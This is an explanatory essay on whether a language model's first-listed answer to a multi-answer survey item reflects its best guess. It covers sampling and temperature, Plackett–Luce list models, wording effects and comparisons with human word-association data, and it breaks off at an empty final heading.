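# Does a language model's first-listed answer reflect its best guess?

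## What the first answer in a list could mean

A multi-answer item is a question that invites several answers from one respondent. Survey researchers put such items to people and now also to large language models, sometimes to learn what a model favours and sometimes to use it as a cheap stand-in for human respondents. A model usually writes its answers one after another, and researchers often treat the first as its best guess.

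For *ProtoQA*, a question set in the style of the American game show *Family Feud*, Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people in the United States to name something that people usually do before they leave the house for work. Suppose a researcher asks a language model for three answers to the same question and gets "take a shower", "eat breakfast" and "lock the front door", in that order. An answer's place in the list is its output rank, so "take a shower" has rank 1.

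The shower may come first because it is the answer the model would have given if the researcher had allowed only one. It may also come first because people mention it most. Of the 100 people, 43 gave an answer about showering or cleaning, 30 mentioned breakfast, and the other 27 gave less common answers such as locking up, saying goodbye and praying. Or the model may have followed the order of a morning, from shower to breakfast to front door. All three explanations would produce the same list here, so we can't tell from a single reply which is right.

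### How a model writes a list

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. As Keeling and Street explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), the model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. In their example, a model asked who directed *Fight Club* may produce "David" on the first pass and "Fincher" on the next, when "David" is part of its input.

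The software can pick in different ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling is a lottery in which each token's chance equals its probability, and a setting called temperature makes the lottery more or less even. The network computes a raw score xₖ for each token k, and the temperature T enters when the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

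If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Temperature changes how often the model picks the most probable token but not how the tokens rank, so a researcher who asks once at a high temperature may well see a less probable one listed first. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the model samples. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p.

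Most answers are longer than one token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that choosing the best token at each step, as greedy decoding does, can lead away from the answer that is more likely as a whole. Suppose "take" has a probability of 0.40 as the opening token and "eat" has 0.35. "Take" is followed by "a shower" half the time, because people also take vitamins and take the dog out, while "eat" is followed by "breakfast" nine times in ten. Greedy decoding then produces "take a shower", which has a probability of 0.20, even though "eat breakfast" has a probability of about 0.32.

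For a list of three answers to a question q, the same rule gives

P(a₁, a₂, a₃ | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂)

The first answer is the only one the model writes without another answer in its input. Once "take a shower" is in the text, repeating it would be odd, and breakfast may become more likely because it is what people do next. The Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of lists, draws each item at random from those remaining, with probability proportional to fixed weights. It covers the first of these effects but not the second. Even the first answer is not quite the same as the answer to a single-answer question, because the prompt already contains the words "name three".

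All of this describes a model that begins its visible answer immediately, and many current models do not. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 5 reasons before the visible text by default, and developers see none of that reasoning unless they request a summary. The model may list five candidates there and reorder them, in which case its first visible answer results from a selection the researcher never saw. Developers can turn the reasoning off on Opus 5, except at the two highest effort levels, but they cannot change temperature, top-p or top-k from their default values. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers using GPT-6 Astra cannot turn its reasoning off, set a temperature or read its token probabilities. Researchers therefore cannot choose greedy decoding with such a model, and apart from asking the model, they can estimate an answer's probability only by asking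 the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes first.

Diffusion language models start from blanks and fill in tokens over many steps, not necessarily in reading order. The sampling method in *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) fills in the tokens with the highest confidence first, wherever they are in the text, so the model may fill in the third item in a list before any other.

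### Kinds of multi-answer item

How informative the order is depends on what the researcher asked for. In free listing, as with the morning question, respondents produce answers from memory, and the instructions often give no rule about order. Boratko and colleagues do require a ranked list from a model, but one of their two scores uses the ranking only to select the first k answers. It adds up the sizes of the groups of human answers that these match, then divides by the best possible total. Shower and breakfast score 43 + 30 = 73 points in either order. A high score therefore gives little information about the first answer in particular, unless k is 1.

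A ranked-guess item tells the model to order its answers by likelihood. In *BAS* (2026), for example, the model must list exactly k different candidates from most to least likely, then, in a second step, assign them probabilities that sum to 1. The first answer is then the model's stated best guess, but it may not be consistent with the model's other behavior.

In a select-all-that-apply question, the model chooses from a given list of options, such as eight possible symptoms of flu lettered A to H. If it answers "A, C, F", it may be most confident in A, or it may equally have gone through the list in order and written down each letter that fit. The same ambiguity arises when a model is asked to give one text several labels. If a customer complains about a late parcel and then about a rude driver, the model may list "late delivery" before "staff conduct" because the complaint mentions them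 in that order, or because the coding instructions do.

Output rank must be distinguished from presentation order, which is the order in which the researcher puts options or questions in the prompt. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gives questionnaires to models and can reverse or shuffle both options and questions. If the options are reordered and the model still lists the same symptom first, it did not merely copy the prompt's order. If the first answer changes with the order of the options, its rank reflects the prompt more than the symptoms of flu. The software can also send a whole questionnaire as a "battery", which the model answers in one reply. That reply is also a list, but its first line answers the first question, so its position reflects only presentation order.

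### Three meanings of "best guess"

A model's best guess is the answer that ranks highest on some stated measure. Three measures matter for lists, and the top answer may differ between them.

One meaning of "best guess" is the answer the model gives most often when a researcher asks for a single answer many times, each time in a fresh conversation. The frequencies of the different answers are the single-answer distribution, which a researcher can also calculate from token probabilities if they are available. If 60 out of 100 replies name a shower, the shower is the best guess in this sense, provided that "have a wash" and "shower" are counted as the same answer. The frequencies also depend on the sampling settings. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1 as the least arbitrary choice, since these leave the probabilities as the model learned them, but they see no established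 mechanism that would make the frequencies track a degree of belief.

When a question has several right answers, how often a model gives one of them can understate its confidence in that answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 replies, 6 name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. A method that treats agreement between replies as confidence gives acetaminophen only 0.3, although it is a good answer and 18 of the 20 replies are correct. The morning question also has several right answers, so if a model names the shower in 45% of its replies, that figure does not measure how sure it is that people shower before work.

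Another measure is the highest stated probability, a figure that the model writes out on request. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which offers four cities as possible capitals of Australia and asks for a letter and a percentage. The percentage has a clear meaning when a question has one right answer, but for a list the researcher has to decide what it measures. Showering and eating breakfast can both get 99% as things people do before work, but their probabilities of being the most common answer can't add up to more than 100%.

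The remaining measure uses the model's hidden states, the long rows of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a question together with a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. The best guess is the candidate with the highest classifier score. They call this score "internal" and distinguish it from "external" scores, which use only the model's output probabilities. An external score is either the probability of writing the answer or the probability of the word "True" when the researcher asks whether the answer is correct. For each question, they form pairs of one right and one wrong answer and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the score ranks the right answer higher, so the same model can know a fact by one score and not by another. The internal score requires access to the model's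 hidden states, which the companies behind closed models rarely give.

Choosing a measure has long been difficult in multiple-choice testing too. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares several rules for deciding what a model's answer is. A researcher can let the model write freely, compare the probabilities of the options' wordings or of their labels, or have the model rate each option on a scale.

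Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose a test of whether a model acts on an underlying belief. If it does, a single hidden number for each case should let an observer predict the model's responses to many differently worded questions. They also ask whether that number belongs to the model as a whole or to one instance of it, meaning the model plus the text of a particular conversation. This matters for lists because by rank 3 the conversation contains two answers that were not there at rank 1. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) takes up Herrmann and Levinstein's view that anyone who attributes a belief to a model should look for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and should not rely on one verbal report. By that standard, a first-listed answer alone is not enough to attribute a belief to the model.

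### The model's favourite and people's favourite

None of these measures gives the modal human answer, which is the answer that the most people gave. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, distinguish two ways of using a model to approximate human answers. In emulation, the model answers as if it were one respondent, and the researcher adds up many such replies. In estimation, the model directly predicts what share of a population chose each option. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) includes an estimation prompt that gives the model a description of a group, a question and its options, and has it estimate the percentage of the group who chose each one. Neither task requires the model to say which answer it favours itself.

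A model's prediction of what people will say can differ from its own answer. Suppose most people in a survey say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model could predict this correctly and still give Canberra nearly all the probability when it answers for itself. Conversely, a model might name the shower whenever it gives one answer, and so agree with the 43 people, yet rank breakfast highest when the researcher asks for percentages. The prediction and the model's own answer are close in the morning question because the wording is already about what people usually do. They would be further apart in an item such as "name three problems that your country faces".

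The human ranking was also produced differently from the model's. The 100 respondents gave one answer each, so "shower first, breakfast second" reflects how many people gave each answer, while the model's list is the order of answers within one reply. A person asked for three things might also list them in the order they do them in the morning, but a survey that collected one answer from each person would not show this.

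Trusting the first answer therefore involves two claims. The first is that first-listed answers match people's answers better than later ones do, which can be checked with human answers alone. The second is that this better match reflects the model's confidence, and checking that requires a separate measure of confidence. The first claim could be true and the second false if, for example, the model had learned from its training text to mention common things first, regardless of how confident it was in each.

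A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A rank has no percentage attached, so the order of a list cannot be well or badly calibrated until someone assigns a percentage to each rank, for example by counting how often first-listed answers are correct.

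## What sequential generation predicts about the first answer

In the product that gives a list's probability, P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂), only the first factor is free of earlier answers. To work out how often a model puts breakfast second, a researcher has to go through every answer x that could come first and add up the results:

P(a₂ = breakfast) = Σₓ P(a₁ = x) × P(a₂ = breakfast | a₁ = x)

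The figure for rank 2 therefore combines the model's tendency to answer "breakfast" with the effect of what it wrote before. That is a good reason to treat rank 1 differently from the other ranks, but not a reason to treat it as the model's best guess. The product rule is an identity, so it holds for any list. If a model always wrote its answers in alphabetical order, "breakfast" would always come before "shower", and the rule would still hold. A prediction about the model's best guess needs a further assumption about how each answer changes the probability of the next.

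### Drawing from what is left

The simplest such assumption is the Plackett–Luce model. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. For a language model, the natural values for the fixed weights are the single-answer probabilities. Writing down an answer then only removes it from the remaining options.

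Suppose a model gives the answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that people divide in the same way, so that half of them say A. If the model happens to list B first, A and C remain with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and A comes second with a chance of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The same step gives the probability of all six possible lists:

| List | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 | 0.300 |
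| A, C, B | 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 | 0.200 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 | 0.214 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 × 0.2/0.7 | 0.086 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 × 0.5/0.8 | 0.125 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 | 0.075 |

The expected human match at a rank is the average human share of the answers that appear there. At rank 1 it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. In the table, the probability of being listed second is 0.214 + 0.125 = 0.339 for A, 0.300 + 0.075 = 0.375 for B, and 0.200 + 0.086 = 0.286 for C. The expected match at rank 2 is therefore 0.339 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.3 + 0.286 × 0.2 = 0.34. Because the three human shares add up to 1 in every list, the expected match at rank 3 is the remaining 0.28.

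Greedy decoding always produces A, B, C, because the most probable Plackett–Luce ranking sorts the weights in descending order, as *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) notes. The human match is then 0.50 at the first rank, 0.30 at the second and 0.20 at the third. If the order is unrelated to popularity, the match averages a third at every rank. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the weights before rescaling them, and the result falls between plain sampling and greedy decoding.

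| How the order arises | Match at rank 1 | Match at rank 2 | Match at rank 3 | Lists that open with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 66% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Arbitrary order | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |

So sampling alone makes the human match fall from the first rank to the last, without the model sorting anything by confidence. But this fall is an average over many lists and is a poor guide to any one of them. The model's favourite comes first in only half of the lists at temperature 1. In about 41 lists out of 100, the second answer is more popular with people than the first. The average gap between ranks 1 and 2 is small enough that, with these weights, a researcher would need about 120 lists before it was twice its standard error.

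The decline in match down the list also depends on the model and people agreeing. If the model stays the same but 20% of people say A, 30% say B and 50% say C, the expected match rises down the list from 0.29 to 0.32 to 0.39, even though A is still the model's favourite and still comes first most often. A flat or rising match could therefore mean either that the order is uninformative, or that it does reflect the model's preferences but the model's favourites differ from people's.

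The frequencies of the lists also can't show how the model arrived at them. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) describes a second way to generate Plackett–Luce rankings, which is to give each item a score based on its weight, add random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and sort the items by the total. This produces the same frequencies as drawing the items one by one, so we may not be able to tell from a model's lists whether it picked each item in turn or scored all its candidates and then sorted them.

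### How well models fit the baseline

There is some evidence that language models do something like drawing each answer from those not yet listed. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) asked two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with a given actor. It kept the replies in which all three answers were right and converted each layer's output into scores for possible next words. At every step, the layers responsible for most of the factual recall raised the scores of all three answers, including any already written. In the late layers, the attention mechanism, which uses information from earlier text, then lowered the scores of the answers already on the list.

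That is close to Plackett–Luce, except that the networks also used earlier answers to recall new ones. An answer already on the list can therefore change the relative odds of the remaining answers, which Luce's axiom rules out. The first answer has no earlier answers to influence it, which is the best argument for giving rank 1 special treatment.

The sampling rows of the table also assume that the model's probabilities are as spread out as people's answers, and for many models they are not. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times, at a temperature of 1, to draw one outcome from a distribution with the same three weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. GPT-4o gave the most probable outcome in 98% of calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100%, DeepSeek V3.2 in 72% and Gemini 3 Flash in 66%. At GPT-4o's rate, the expected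 human match at rank 1 would be about 0.50, as under greedy decoding, even though the software is sampling.

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, give a reason to expect later training to make a model repeat its most probable answer. If a coin lands heads more often than tails, a model that reproduces the distribution of outcomes should say "heads" as often as the coin lands heads, but a model that has to predict the next toss correctly should say "heads" every time. The first stage of training, on large amounts of text, teaches a model to match a distribution, while later training rewards good single responses and so pushes it towards always giving the most probable one. This makes the first answer in a list a more reliable sign of which answer the model favours, but how often that answer comes first no longer shows how strongly the model favours it. An answer that comes first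 in 98 lists out of 100 might have the support of half the population or nearly all of it.

### One answer, several wordings

In the worked example, A, B and C are single items, but a model chooses between strings of text, and one answer can have several wordings. Suppose a researcher asks for a means of transport and the model gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.30, "automobile" 0.25 and "car" 0.20, with the rest spread thinly over other vehicles. Greedy decoding, which gave the clearest signal in the table above, always puts "bicycle" first, even though the two words for a car have a total probability of 0.45. Sampling puts a car first in 45% of lists and a bicycle first in 30%, so it shows the model's favourite if the researcher counts "automobile" and "car" as the same answer.

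Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described how a rare wording can lower an answer's probability in multiple-choice tests. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A." They corrected for this by dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a bare phrase such as "the answer is:", which removes the penalty for a rare wording. This method suits a fixed set of options. When the model writes its own answers, it is more direct to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer, although Wagner and Abend point out that it is not obvious how to classify a string like "probably heads".

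According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), splitting cannot change the outcome if the total probability of all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The transport example doesn't meet this condition, because the gap between "bicycle" and "automobile" is 0.05 and the other strings total 0.45. If "bicycle" had 0.60 and "automobile" 0.25, the other strings would total 0.15, which is less than the gap of 0.35, so splitting could not change the outcome.

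*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example. The right answer to one question was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its possible opening tokens had a combined probability of 0.501, mainly from "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). Greedy decoding instead chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most probable single token at 0.312. This kind of error becomes rarer as models grow. Among cases where the right answer had substantial probability but greedy decoding opened with something else, the right answer's most probable opening token held 76% of its total probability in the instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 99% in the one with 70 billion. The large models usually failed because a wrong answer's opening was more probable, rather than because the right answer's probability was split. These were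 factual questions with answers of one to three tokens. Everyday activities can be worded in more ways ("shower", "take a shower", "get washed"), so splitting may well persist in larger models for lists like the morning one.

Different wordings of the same answer also disrupt the later ranks. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of "car" against "bicycle" stay at 2 to 3 after the model writes "automobile". In a sensible list, those odds would fall almost to zero, because few people would follow "automobile" with "car".

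Even without synonyms, the first answer depends heavily on its opening token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models factual questions. When a model answered wrongly, they supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. In about two-fifths of the errors made by Llama 3.1, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, a correct opening token was among the model's top candidates, but greedy decoding chose another. A model can therefore list an answer first because its opening token was only slightly more probable than another, which the model might have continued into a correct answer.

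### What a request for a list changes

A model learns from text that contains complete lists, so when the prompt includes "name three", P(a₁) partly reflects how often such lists begin with a₁. "Wake up" is a natural first item in a list of things people do before work, but a dull answer when only one is allowed.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows that the form of a request can change the first answer, though it often doesn't. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, first with the instruction to reply in one word and then without it. Oak was the first tree named in 94% of the one-word replies and 95% of the unrestricted ones. Names of people were the exception. When models had to name a painter in one word, 59% of replies said Picasso, while the unrestricted replies most often named Vincent van Gogh first, probably because "Picasso" is a complete one-word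 answer, unlike van Gogh's name. Neither prompt asked for a list, so this is only indirect evidence about lists.

Jang and colleagues compared single requests with lists, using random draws. When they asked GPT-4o for one toss of a fair coin per call, the same side came up in 95% of the calls. When they asked for two tosses in one reply, heads and tails were equally common overall. They also collected ten lists of 20 draws for each of five distributions and found that the order hardly varied from one list to the next, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. The coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails, and the lists for a skewed five-way distribution grouped equal values together. The model was producing a sequence with the right overall distribution, and the first entry was the opening of that sequence. Survey lists don't repeat answers as these lists did, but they may also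 follow a pattern that determines which answer comes first.

People list some sets in a conventional order, such as the planets outwards from the Sun or the months from January. A model that lists Mercury first is no surer that Mercury is a planet than that Neptune is one. *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) looked for such orders inside a model by asking it for the members of a set and examining its next-token scores at each layer. From about layer 20, the members moved to the top of the scores, and the model then sorted them into an internal order. This order had a correlation of about 0.5 with the conventional one when the researchers supplied the conventional first member as a starting example, but it largely broke down when they started the model elsewhere. They suspect that the order comes from the training text, where such sets usually appear in their conventional sequence, but they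 did not test this directly.

If they are right, reading the token probabilities does not solve the problem, because the convention affects those too. Mercury would have the highest probability at rank 1 because the convention puts it first. Alphabetical and chronological orders would have the same effect and produce something like the bottom row of the table, with no fall in human match. But lists of cities often run from large to small, and lists of painters from famous to obscure. In those lists, the first answer would match people's answers well and later answers would match them less well, whether or not the model was more confident in the first answer than in the third.

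The single answers that Parikh collected suggest that models don't simply put the most common word first. The models' most frequent answer was its category's most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables.

### Reasoning before the list

When a model reasons before it answers, its first visible answer follows a stretch of text r that may already name every candidate. Its probability is an average over all the reasoning texts that the model might have written:

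P(a₁ | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a₁ | q, r)

Rank 1 then loses its one distinguishing property, since other answers may come before it in r. Its meaning depends on how the model ordered the candidates while reasoning. If the model sorted them by how common they are, the visible list will resemble the greedy row of the table, even if they first came up in a quite different order. If it arranged them by time of day, the list will resemble the arbitrary row.

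Token probabilities at the start of the visible list also become harder to interpret. Yeom and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 500 questions in complete sentences and tracked the probability of the right answer's first token through each sentence. It was close to zero except where the answer began, so the informative point comes later when other text precedes the answer. With hidden reasoning, that point may come before the visible list starts. The first listed answer could then have a probability near 1 merely because the model is copying an answer it already wrote in its reasoning.

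Reasoning can also bring up answers that the model would otherwise have missed. Sok and colleagues took the errors that a correct first token had fixed in Llama 3.1 and had the model reason through the same questions 16 times each. At least one attempt reached the right answer for 77% of these errors in the 8-billion-parameter version and 62% in the 70-billion one. The first answer after reasoning may therefore differ from the one the model would have given without reasoning, and may be better. Counting first answers over many runs then estimates P(a₁ | q) for the whole procedure, including the reasoning, the sorting and the habits of list-writing.

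## Comparisons with the answers people give

A researcher can compare a model's first answer with people's answers without knowing how the model arrived at it. But people don't always start their lists with the answer they're surest of, so what the researcher can conclude from a match depends on how people order their answers.

### What people list first

In the Small World of Words, an online project that collects word associations in 20 languages, people see a cue word and type the first three words that come to mind. A Dutch data set from the project covers about 12,600 cue words, each answered by 100 people. People gave 88,280 different words as first responses and 108,678 as third responses, even though there were fewer third responses in total (1.18 million against 1.24 million). First responses to the average cue word were also less varied than second or third ones, which means people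 agreed most on the word they gave first.

People would show some of this agreement even if they did not sort their answers, because popular words tend to come first in random draws, as in the sampling baseline for models.

Later positions also have fewer respondents. Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026), in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, report 318,104 first responses, 8% fewer second responses and 19% fewer third ones. Third responses therefore come more often from people who had plenty to say, and belong more often to cue words that bring a lot to mind. Earlier responses also stay on the screen in grey, so a person's second answer, like a model's, follows existing text. The project's English instructions are to respond only to the cue word, not to previous responses, but people may not always manage this.

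In longer lists, people's answers depend partly on the ones they have already given. *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency* (Heineman, Koenen and Varma, 2024) used lists from 141 undergraduates who had three minutes to name as many animals as they could. The students tended to name several related animals in a row, pause, and then switch to another group. A student who starts with pets may name "lion" tenth and still have no doubt that a lion is an animal.

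The members of a category that most people mention also tend to be the ones people say first. Psychologists have studied such lists since at least 1969, when Battig and Montague published norms for dozens of categories. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers for types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, drinking glasses and cereals. The share of people who named a type had a correlation of 0.75 with the share who named it first, but only −0.09 with the type's average position in people's lists.

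The two correlations are compatible. A rare type that only one person names, and happens to name first, has an average position of 1, while a popular type's average includes all the lists in which it came fourth or fifth. Being said first is a good sign that an answer is popular, but many people give popular answers later in their lists. More people named oats than any other cereal, but wheat ranked highest on availability, a measure that combines how often and how early people name a type. The two measures agreed on the top type in 77% of categories, but on the order of the top five in only 14%.

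The order in which people list answers may also depend on the kind of answer. In *The language of marketing hyperbole and consumer perception* (2023), MacNiven, Lennon and colleagues asked 1,219 people in the United Kingdom for words they associated with Glasgow and its inhabitants. They found evidence that common verbal associations, such as synonyms and opposites, tend to come early, while associations from personal experience tend to come later. Someone might write "busy", which suits any large city, before remembering a particular pie shop. They may be just as sure of the pie shop, and may well care more about it.

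When some answers are better than others, the first one can be a good choice. In Johnson and Raab's 2003 study, handball players watched video scenes of attacks and named things that the player with the ball could do next. The first option they came up with tended to be the best, which supports a rule of thumb called "take the first". But the players were experienced, and the study judged their options by quality. For a survey item such as the morning question, a good first answer is one that many other people give, and a study of practiced handball decisions is weak evidence about that.

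### Which human answers to compare with

If people give several answers each, a researcher can compare a model with their first answers or with all of them. The choice can change the result considerably. De Deyne and Storms (2008), in *Word associations*, mention "blood" and "red" as an example of a very strong first association. They recommend asking for several responses in such cases because this gives better estimates of the weaker associations. Suppose that 100 people each give three associations for "blood", with these results for two of the words:

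| Answer | People who gave it first | People who gave it in any position |
|---|---|---|
| red | 60 | 70 |
| vein | 5 | 50 |

A model lists "red" first and "vein" second. Its match with people's first answers falls from 60% for "red" to 5% for "vein", while its match with all their answers falls only from 70% to 50%. The model's list is the same in both comparisons, so the steeper fall reflects how people order their associations and is not evidence that the model was much less confident in "vein".

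The percentage also depends on whether the denominator is people or answers. Of the 100 people, 70 said "red", but those 70 mentions are only 23% of the 300 answers given. Nobody gives the same word twice, so no word could make up more than a third of the answers. A reported match of 23% may therefore be for an answer that most people mentioned.

When a survey collects one answer from each person, as in the morning question, people's first answers are the natural comparison. If people can tick or list several things, all their answers are relevant, and a model's second answer can be as good a match as its first. In either case, the researcher should compare every rank of the model's list with the same set of human answers. Comparing the model's first answers with people's first answers, and its second with their second, would instead test whether the model orders things as people do.

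Open-ended survey questions raise a further difficulty because models say more than people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) included an open question about how people wanted drone operators to handle their data. Language models' answers had a median of four themes and 31 words, compared with one theme and 12 words for people's answers. A theme that appears in 40% of answers makes up 40% of all the themes mentioned if each answer has one theme, but only 10% if each has four. Keeping only the first theme from each model's answer would make the counts comparable, but the researcher would need to establish that the first theme is the model's main one.

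### Word associations from language models

Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku the same task as the human participants in the Small World of Words. They asked each model for three associations with each of about 12,000 English cue words, and repeated every request 100 times to match the 100 human respondents. The prompt included one example, with "water", "beach" and "sun" as the responses to "sea".

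After cleaning, the data contained 116,640 different responses from people, 105,367 from Llama, 41,369 from Mistral and 15,275 from Haiku. Some of this variety was meaningless, since the data still contained nonsense such as instructions run together into one word. Mistral also often responded with "input" or "output", words from the prompt.

These data contain over three million responses, but the published analysis does not show whether first responses match people better than later ones. Abramski and colleagues built networks in which the link from "dog" to "cat" has a strength of 20 if "cat" appears 20 times among the responses to "dog", whether it came first or third. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, also combined all three positions. They used 40 emotionally loaded Slovene words and found that 23% of associations overlapped between people and Claude 3.7 Sonnet,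 18% between people and Llama 3.3, and 14% between people and a model built for Slovene. Overlap between people typically doesn't exceed 40%, so Claude's 23% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. One reason for the gap is that the models almost never gave opposites, which are strong associations for people.

The most detailed study of first responses is *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026). They used Abramski and colleagues' procedure to test Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 490 cue words from the English Small World of Words. Each model gave three responses to each cue 100 times, at four temperatures from 0.3 to 2. They analysed only the first response in each list.

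To measure how typical a response is, they start from the share of people who gave it first. For a cue c and a response r,

S1(c, r) = people who gave r first ÷ people who gave any first response to c

Some cues have one dominant response and others have many weak ones, so a share of 10% can be high for one cue and low for another. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore convert each share to a standardized strength:

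SS1(c, r) = (S1(c, r) − mean) / standard deviation

A response's score is the number of standard deviations its S1 lies above or below the mean S1 of all the different first responses that people gave to that cue. A score of 0 means that the response is as common as the average human response. A response that nobody gave has an S1 of 0 and therefore a negative score. A model's typicality for a cue is the average score of its 100 first responses, counting repeated responses each time.

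For example, people gave 30 different first responses to the cue "beach", so the average share per response is 1/30, or 3.3%. "Sand" accounted for 47% of the answers. Assuming the other 29 responses split the remaining 53% evenly, the standard deviation is about 8.1 percentage points. "Sand" then scores 5.4, each of the other human responses scores −0.2, and anything nobody said scores −0.4. People's own average score is 2.4, because just over half of them said something other than "sand".

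Qwen answered "sand", people's most common answer, all 100 times at temperature 1, so its typicality under the same assumption would be 5.4, more than twice that of people. Mistral said "sand" in 49% of its lists, close to the human figure, and gave 17 different first responses. Llama was less varied than people, with only 4 different responses, but it also said "sand" less often than they did, in 31% of its lists.

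Over all 490 cues, the averages were as follows.

| Respondents | Temperature | Different first responses per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
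| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

A model can raise its typicality by repeating the most popular response, so a score above 1.67 does not make Qwen more humanlike than people are. Greedy decoding had a higher human match at rank 1 than sampling in the earlier worked example for the same reason. Rodriguez and colleagues describe Qwen as behaving like a single typical person rather than like 100 different people.

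Typicality also varied widely between cues. Qwen's was 4.5 or more for a quarter of them, but each model had a negative average for some cues, meaning that its usual first response was one that few or no people gave.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a model's most probable responses tend to be the ones that many people give. Two results support this. Responses are more typical at lower temperatures, where the models choose their most probable responses more often. In every model, typicality is also higher when repeats are counted than when each distinct response counts once, so the responses that a model repeats are more typical than those it gives rarely.

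This makes it more plausible that first-listed answers match people better than later ones do, but the evidence is only indirect. All the results compare one first response with another, such as a first response that appears in 90 lists with one that appears in 2, and not the first response in a list with the second. If Qwen wrote "sand" and then "sea" every time, both could be highly typical. Or the second response could usually be much less typical, but only because the model has already used the most popular one.

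A model's preference for common words could also make its first answers more typical, whatever its confidence, if common words are also common associations. People's first responses were on average about as frequent in Wikipedia as the cue words, while Qwen's were nearly five times as frequent. The effect was small, though, as the difference between people and the three models explained less than 1% of the variation in relative frequency. And in the single answers that Parikh collected, the most common word was usually not the top answer.

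### Questions with survey answers

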